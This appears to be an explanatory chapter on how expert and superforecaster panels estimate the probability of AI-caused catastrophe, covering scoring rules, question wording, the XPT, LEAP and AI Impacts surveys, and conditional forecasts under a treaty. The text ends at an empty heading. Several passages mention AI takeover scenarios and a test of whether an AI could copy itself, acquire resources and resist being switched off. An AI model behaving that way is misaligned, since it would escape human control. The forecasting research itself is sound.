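# Expert forecasts of catastrophic AI risk, and how they change under an international treaty

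## What these forecasts are and who makes them

A forecast of catastrophic AI risk is a probability that AI will cause a disaster of a stated size by a stated date, such as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population before 2050. This probability can't be calculated from records of past events, so research teams ask people to estimate it. They put the same written question to specialists in AI and to people with a good record at forecasting in general, then combine the answers into one figure, often the median. Researchers call the asking *elicitation* and the combined figure an *aggregate*. Some teams also ask how likely the same disaster would be if governments had signed a treaty limiting AI development. A forecast that assumes a condition like this is called a *conditional forecast*.

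For years these numbers circulated mainly among AI researchers, who nicknamed them "p(doom)". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), they reached a wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

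### Probability as a degree of belief

An insurer can estimate that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident this year by counting accidents among a hundred thousand similar drivers. Forecasters can't do this for an AI catastrophe, because there is only one future and no set of comparable worlds in which to count catastrophes. They do look for substitutes, such as how often new technologies have killed millions of people or how often one species has displaced another, but these give very different rates, and choosing one requires judgement.

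So the number has to mean something else. On the usual reading it is a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. A bet makes this concrete. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% would think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (Nobody collects on an extinction ticket, which is a real nuisance for anyone who wants to pay forecasters for accuracy.)

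A person's degrees of belief must be consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%, and extinction cannot be more likely than a wider class of catastrophes that includes it. Two well-informed people can meet these requirements and still hold very different probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They warn in a footnote that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

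Much of the public alarm in 2026 came from people hearing subjective judgments as measured rates. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. The same 10% would sound like a failure rate if it came from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving a number at all, since no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction.

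### Odds and conditional probabilities

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, 10% gives 1/9, and 1% gives 1/99. For rare events, odds make the size of a change easier to see. A one-point rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while one from 50% to 51% raises them by about 4%. Odds are also easy to update on new evidence. If an observation is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds quadruple from 1/99 to 4/99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 3.9%.

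A *conditional probability*, written P(C|A), is the probability of C given that A holds. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts an ordinary forecasting question, "Will the Democrats win the next election?", with a conditional one, "If they win, how does that affect the chances of a stock market crash?"

The *law of total probability* ties the two sorts of forecast together:

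P(C) = P(C|A)P(A) + P(C|not A)P(not A)

Let C be a catastrophe and A a treaty. Suppose a forecaster gives the treaty a 20% chance, and puts the catastrophe at 4% if the treaty exists and 9% if it does not. Then

P(C) = 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.008 + 0.072 = 0.08

The forecaster's overall risk estimate of 8% already accounts for the chance of a treaty. The forecaster puts the risk at 4% with a treaty and 9% without one, so comparing 4% with 8% understates the difference.

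The formula can also show whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. A forecaster who says 8% overall, 4% with a treaty and 7% without one has contradicted themselves, and a team that asks for all the numbers can catch the error and ask the forecaster about it.

The five-point gap does not by itself show that signing a treaty would reduce risk by five points. The forecast that assumes a treaty also reflects the circumstances that might lead governments to sign one, such as a frightening accident or already good relations between them.

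### Scores and calibration

Once a question has an answer, there are two standard ways to score the forecast. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, though some authors flip the sign of the logarithmic score so that higher is better.

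| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both scores give forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Their expected Brier score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p−q), which is zero only at p = q, so reporting any other probability makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic score has the same property, and statisticians call such formulas *proper scoring rules*.

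The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters a lot for rare disasters. If the event happens, a person who said 0.1% and a person who said 1% get almost the same Brier score, although one thought it ten times less likely. Their logarithmic scores differ clearly, and a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty. If the event doesn't happen, as is usually the case, the two people get similar scores under either method.

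*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated, but the forecasts would not show which days were more likely to be wet.

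Forecasts near zero are also very hard to check. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and 1% is right, there is about a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true rate is 0.1%, that chance is about 90%. Even 100 resolved questions with no events would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was correct. AI catastrophe has no past cases to check against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a similar lack of resolved forecasts about when AI will match humans at most valuable work. A good forecaster's record comes from other, shorter-term questions.

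### One person's number and a panel's

The best-known public estimate comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In July 2023, he put the risk that AI would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He did not give a date or define that outcome.

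A year later the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It presented this alongside the estimate of the institute's own expert panel, which was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, but they may not be about the same event. Amodei never named a year, and "really, really badly" could cover a permanent dictatorship in which few people die. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, but the two figures don't show how much.

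Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has given more exact forecasts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano spoke that month only of "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. In a lecture in Toronto in November, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a lone civilian against the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped the true figure was lower because governments might step in.

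So the 50% figure is a conditional forecast, P(takeover | full speed). Days later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the coming year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions that would slow them down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). The two forecasts are consistent, since a 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year. And if the risk with racing is above Christiano's overall figure for the year, the risk with a slowdown must be below it, by the law of total probability. Constantin (2026) presented Christiano's remark about orders of magnitude as a point estimate in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

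Other public estimates cover different events and dates. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, at 10–20% for extinction and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) adds the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless, both because of these differences and because the people who volunteer a number in public are not a representative sample of any group.

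A panel deals with both problems. The organisers fix the event and the date, choose the members before seeing their forecasts, and can publish the spread of opinion as well as the median. They can also ask again a year later to see what changed. Readers can therefore find out what the panel was estimating, but the estimate may still be wrong. A median can hide the views of the few members who understand the subject best, and one well-placed person may know things that the panel does not.

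### Who does the forecasting

Most panels draw on *domain experts*, such as machine-learning researchers, AI policy staff and economists, who are chosen for their knowledge. Many have never had a forecast scored for accuracy. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved fairly soon.

The superforecasters came out of a US effort to improve intelligence forecasting. After the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, US intelligence agencies hired the psychologist Philip Tetlock to find better ways of forecasting, according to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. His team, the Good Judgment Project, won a large geopolitical tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team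 beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by training its members against common biases. Skill at geopolitical questions may or may not carry over to forecasts about the year 2100.

A *platform* is a website where people post forecasts on shared questions and the operator scores and combines them. Metaculus, the main one for AI, is open to the public and also has a team of Pro Forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of these Pro Forecasters with the best AI forecasting programs.

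The other organisations that matter here work in quite different ways:

- The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, puts experts and superforecasters on the same questions. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* also lists conditional forecasts of policies among its products.
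- AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the leading machine-learning conferences. Thousands reply, but nobody selects them for skill at forecasting.
- Samotsvety is close to the opposite: a small team of forecasters with strong competition records who discuss a question among themselves and publish a joint estimate.
- MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with the University of Queensland on the study of 272 experts. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise.

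### Why policymakers ask, and why they ask about a treaty

Officials who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, mostly unstated ones. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). People at a congressional hearing on AI risk assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly any of them state their own estimate. Published estimates give them something to disagree with. Karger compares these to inflation forecasts. Forecasters have answered regular surveys on inflation since the 1960s, and central bankers follow how expectations change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a formal process for US policymakers to request forecasts relevant to their work.

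Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance, so they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. A treaty is an obvious condition to ask about. One country that restrains its own developers may only hand the lead to another, so proposals for strict limits tend to be international. Such limits would require spending on inspections and would delay or prevent some of the benefits of AI. The case for accepting these drawbacks rests largely on how much lower the risk would be with the agreement than without it, and the two conditional forecasts are an attempt to estimate that difference. They cannot settle the choice, because two governments could accept the same forecasts and still decide differently if they care about different things.

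### The order of the work

A team that sets out to produce such an estimate has roughly these jobs to do, in this order:

1. Define the catastrophe, and word the question so that two readers would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Choose the forecasters and run the panel.
3. Find a way to reward honest answers when the outcome comes too late to check.
4. Combine many forecasts into one number.
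5. Decide what part language models should play as forecasters.
6. Check how far anyone should trust the result.
7. Attach a condition, and collect forecasts both with and without it.
8. Apply this to an international agreement on AI, spelling out who signs, what the agreement forbids and how anyone would verify it.
9. Work out whether the gap between the two forecasts reflects an effect of the treaty, and test that reading.
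10. Decide which decisions the numbers can support.

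## Defining the catastrophe and wording the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP expert panel's forecasts for AI disasters of two sizes, collected in the panel's ninth wave in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median forecast for an AI catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity by 2050 was much lower, at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid.

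A reporter could truthfully describe any of these figures as the experts' estimate of the risk of an AI disaster by 2050. So the question has to specify how bad the event must be, when it must happen by, what part AI must play in it, and who will decide whether it happened.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The best-known exercises ask about quite different events. The last row of the table comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran for AI Impacts and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

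| Source of the question | What has to happen | Could it happen with no deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| XPT and LEAP, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | No |
| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | No |
| LEAP, major harm | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Yes |
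| Samotsvety | "Misaligned AI takeover" | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | Yes |

A tenth of the world's population is over 800 million people, so a war that killed everyone in the United States and Russia would fall well short of the threshold. A collapse that killed a billion people over thirty years might also fall short, because the deaths have to occur within five years. Around 60 million people die in a normal year, so nearly 4% of the population would die in any five years even without a catastrophe. A question writer who uses this threshold has to specify whether those deaths count towards the 10%.

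Deaths can in principle be counted. Deciding whether humanity has lost control of its future is much harder, but leaving that question out excludes the outcome that many AI researchers fear most. If AI systems with goals their developers never intended took over every government and left people alive but powerless, Samotsvety's forecast would cover the event, but the XPT's two questions would not. If a terrorist group used an obedient AI model to design a virus that killed a billion people, that could meet the XPT threshold, but it would not be a takeover. Neither event includes the other, so a forecast of one cannot be calculated from a forecast of the other.

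The deadline matters as much as the threshold. Saeri and colleagues asked about 2025 to 2030, LEAP asks about 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the main AI Impacts questions have no date at all. If the yearly risk never changed, a 5% chance over a century would come to about 0.26% over any five years. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 for their catastrophe. Someone who sets "5%" from one survey against "0.3%" from another may therefore have found no disagreement about the pace of the danger. (The yearly risk probably does change, so this is only a rough conversion.)

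Many public estimates leave out the date, as Amodei's did, or attach a condition, as Christiano's did. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two examples from AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These statements don't show which of the two is more worried, even though Williams gave the higher number.

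A definition also has to specify what part AI must play in the catastrophe. LEAP asked experts for the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecasts were 15% and 10% by 2100. The institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as large and separate. If a military AI system misreads a radar signal and a nuclear war follows, these two groups could agree on every fact and still disagree on whether AI caused the war.

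### Which gaps come from definitions

Some published numbers differ only because they use different definitions. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The same people answered both questions in the same months, so the more than fivefold difference comes entirely from the size of the event.

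The gap between LEAP and the MIT study looks worse, but the MIT study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, assuming business as usual. LEAP's figure for the same year is 0.3%, over thirty times lower. But the experts in the MIT study could count a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Their forecasts therefore don't mean that each of the 18 risks has a more than 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

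Definitions don't explain all of the differences between forecasts. XPT superforecasters and AI experts disagreed even though they answered the same extinction question with the same deadline. Their median forecasts were 0.38% and 3%, respectively.

### Who decides that it happened

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. LEAP's ninth wave provided a good test of them. The institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds of this by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

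The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count, because the criteria required a restriction on release and Anthropic had already released both models. The order still seems like the kind of event the question was about, since a major government had cut off access to some of the most capable models in the world. The institute said it would watch the news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for an action that might count.

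The ruling was right, because the panel had answered the question as written, and changing the rules after the event would have been unfair to the forecasters who had read them carefully. Those who expected a late date, for example, had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a model and leave its publication alone, which is close to what the US then did. An official who wanted to know when governments would start to intervene would still learn more from a question about restrictions on "release or access". The criteria also need to cover other unclear cases, such as whether it counts as a restriction when a company delays a model because officials asked it to, with no written order.

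It is harder to find someone to judge a forecast of catastrophe. Nobody would be alive to confirm human extinction. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could probably agree on the rough death toll, but they might argue about the cause for decades, as people still argue about the origin of COVID-19.

One option is to let a panel decide which outcome occurred. For its scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress, LEAP asked forecasters what share of panellists would later pick each scenario as the best match for reality. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, and corrected the report after critics objected. The corrected version says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone who was certain that exactly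 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has gone further than anyone else in testing how wording changes AI researchers' answers. In October 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the published paper, reports that the team collected about 21,800 names, found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation offered $50 and didn't mention risk.

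Almost everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each then received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

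| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The third row should be lower than the second, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. Deliberate misuse is another. Yet the narrower event got the higher forecasts. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the forecasts are inconsistent across the group, but no individual contradicted themselves. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce between two random groups. The 2022 survey had the same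 pattern, with means of 20.5% for the narrower event and 15.7% for the broader one. Naming a specific route to disaster probably makes it easier to picture.

A small shift in opinion doubled the median from 5% to 10% between those two questions. People like round numbers, so many respondents say 5% and many others say 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving 10% or more passes one half. Here that share went from 47% to 51%. The same habit helps to explain why the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Opinion could change a good deal without moving the median, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys.

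The mean forecast in the first row was 9%, against 16.2% in the second, even though two features of the first question should have pushed its forecasts up. "Extremely bad" is a broader description than extinction or disempowerment, and the question was conditional on very powerful AI existing. The format probably explains the lower mean, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and so leave some probability for the other four.

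Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only slightly. Either respondents expect nearly all of the risk to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

Wording had even larger effects on the survey's questions about timing. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do all *tasks* better than people by 2047, but not until 2116 for all *occupations*. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly seventy years.

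Critics have worried more about who responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, lead author Katja Grace answers that people who care about AI risk are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of very advanced AI. Among those who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence that the headline number did not come from worried volunteers. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

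Grace concedes a different weakness, which is that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in about other dangers, and Grace thinks the share for extinction may be low. Journalists who report the figure as a "5% chance of human extinction" leave out half of the question.

The 2023 results date from less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but has not published the results. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions and samples differed, and neither result is a probability of catastrophe.

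Different groups can give different forecasts even when the question is worded the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence a probability of more than 10%. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave such outcomes a probability of 10% or more.

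### Small probabilities

People find it hard to express very small chances, and the answer format can greatly change the numbers they give. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on college graduates alongside the XPT. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. According to AI Impacts, another prompt began with examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". With that prompt, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

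The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the effect. A useful follow-up would keep the "1 in X" format but replace the lightning example with more likely events, such as a coin landing heads or a lifetime risk of dying in a car crash.

At an extinction risk of 1 in 15 million per 80 years, humanity could expect to last about a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts around a million. The lower number was therefore not necessarily the more careful one. The graduates who answered in this format probably knew no more about extinction than the others, and used the lightning figure to judge how small a number to give.

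Grace doubts that experts would make the same mistake. A researcher whose real estimate was one in a million, but who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 and seems unlikely to type 5. Those who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is persuasive about the median, though many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities far below 1%. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter agreed that superforecasters would be less affected than the public but pointed out that the effect could still be large. If the format lowered their XPT forecast of 0.38% by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 260,000. Nobody has published a test of how the format affects superforecasters.

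Rounding distorts short-range forecasts more. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. An answer box that accepts only whole numbers would turn this into either 0%, which means a catastrophe is impossible, or 1%, which is about twelve times the actual forecast.

The format also affects how readers perceive the results. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) summarises research showing that people tend to see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "5 in 100". Below 1%, where percentages need decimals, frequencies may be clearer, but readers struggle to compare "1 in X" figures when X varies. The paper recommends giving the same number in more than one format. An online form could do this for forecasters too, by displaying "1 in 1,250" when someone types 0.08%.

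Briefing material is another source of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. XPT organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant later suspected that others had seen the highest estimates on the list, around 10%, as extreme and been reluctant to go above them. The AI experts' median of 3% would fit this account, but the superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, so the anchor can't have been very strong for everyone. A team can measure the effect by collecting a first forecast before anyone reads the briefing, or by giving a random half of the panel a version without numbers.

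Published forecasts can also anchor the answers in later studies. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and warned that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts.

### A checklist for the question

The economist Jason Abaluck wants regulators to act on automated forecasts of AI risk, and such forecasts need questions as precise as betting-market contracts. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five components that every question must specify and illustrates them with an imagined disaster. These are the first five items below, and the last two cover gaps in his list.

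1. State the condition, if there is one. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI gives the public access to a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Abaluck names three such safeguards, and a final version would need to say what happens if OpenAI adopts only two.
2. Name the outcome and how severe it must be. The example is a biological incident, carried out with AI's help, that kills at least a million people.
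3. Set the deadline, here 1 June 2029. If the condition could come true at any time before 1 June 2028, also decide whether forecasters should allow for the extra months of exposure that an early release would bring.
4. Say where the harm must fall and on whom. Abaluck counts human deaths anywhere in the world.
5. Specify the causal role of AI. Abaluck requires that the incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that this access contributed substantially. The second test is easier to meet, so in practice it will decide most disputes.
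6. Name the person or body that will decide, the evidence they will use, and a substitute in case they no longer exist.
7. Choose the answer format and test it. Allow decimals, show each answer in two formats, and keep a record of every example and earlier forecast that the panel saw.

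## Choosing the forecasters and running the panel

Even with a well-worded question, a team can get very different answers depending on whom it asks. On the XPT's question about extinction from AI, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. A year later, a smaller study deliberately recruited people who disagreed, and one side's median was more than 150 times the other's.

The organizers also have to decide whether and how the panel members will work together. The main studies have used a tournament with team debates, a collaboration between opponents, anonymous rounds of feedback, and a standing panel that answers new questions every month.

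### A tournament with debate

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80 of them. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others were experts on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or extinction risks in general.

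Everyone went through four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined a team of superforecasters or a team of experts, read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team read the reasons that another team had written, and its members gave their final forecasts.

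The organisers kept the groups apart at first to record what people believed before anyone could influence them, and to let each side work out its case before meeting the other. Participants could win prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For events after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

These were the median forecasts for AI at the end:

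| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' forecast of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times for 2100. But the difference between the two forecasts grew from about 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to about 2.6 for 2100.

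The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, but they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar also reports that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of the time of 100 new researchers, if dividing it among the different risks.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed over four months of debate, even among the most active participants, and even though participants were offered money for persuading others. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out after the tournament, so the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they mostly kept their earlier forecasts.

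Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the tournament spread efforts to persuade people too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of them, but he would have preferred to argue about the few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. Another participant, whose teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. A third kept wanting to set up a call. The XPT may have shown only that it is hard to change people's views on existential risk in a comment thread.

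Dropout is a more serious problem for the medians. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments that extinction is likely. This is speculation, but a team can check part of it with little effort by comparing the first-stage forecasts of people who left with those of people who stayed. If the forecasts differ, the final median partly reflects who stayed to the end.

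### A collaboration between opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute removed many of these obstacles in its next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks on AI risk alone, with video calls as well as written discussion.

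The institute split them into two groups of 11, the sceptics and the concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours each on the study, and the concerned participants 31.

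Both groups estimated the probability of an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% after eight weeks, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to the modest fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Both groups had listened, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

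Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. For each one, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and what they would believe after a yes or a no. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and resist attempts to switch it off. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

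An example from the study helps explain why such questions have so little effect. In it, a sceptic gives existential catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks a question is 20% likely to resolve "yes". A "yes" would raise the sceptic's forecast of catastrophe to 3.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. The study counted this as a highly informative question, but even a "yes" would leave the sceptic's forecast far below 20%.

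In these forecasts, people predict how they would change their own minds, which they may not know. The best crux also has the kind of wording problem described in the previous section. One reader asked whether "resisting attempts to switch it off" means paying for copies on several cloud services or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a different question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. Because this question changed both the deadline and the list of bad outcomes, the forecasts don't establish that the groups disagree mainly about timing. Asking about extinction alone over a thousand years, and about the longer list by 2100, would show how much each change narrowed the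 gap.

Few of the sceptics found their own forecasts reassuring. One wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy.

### Anonymous rounds of feedback

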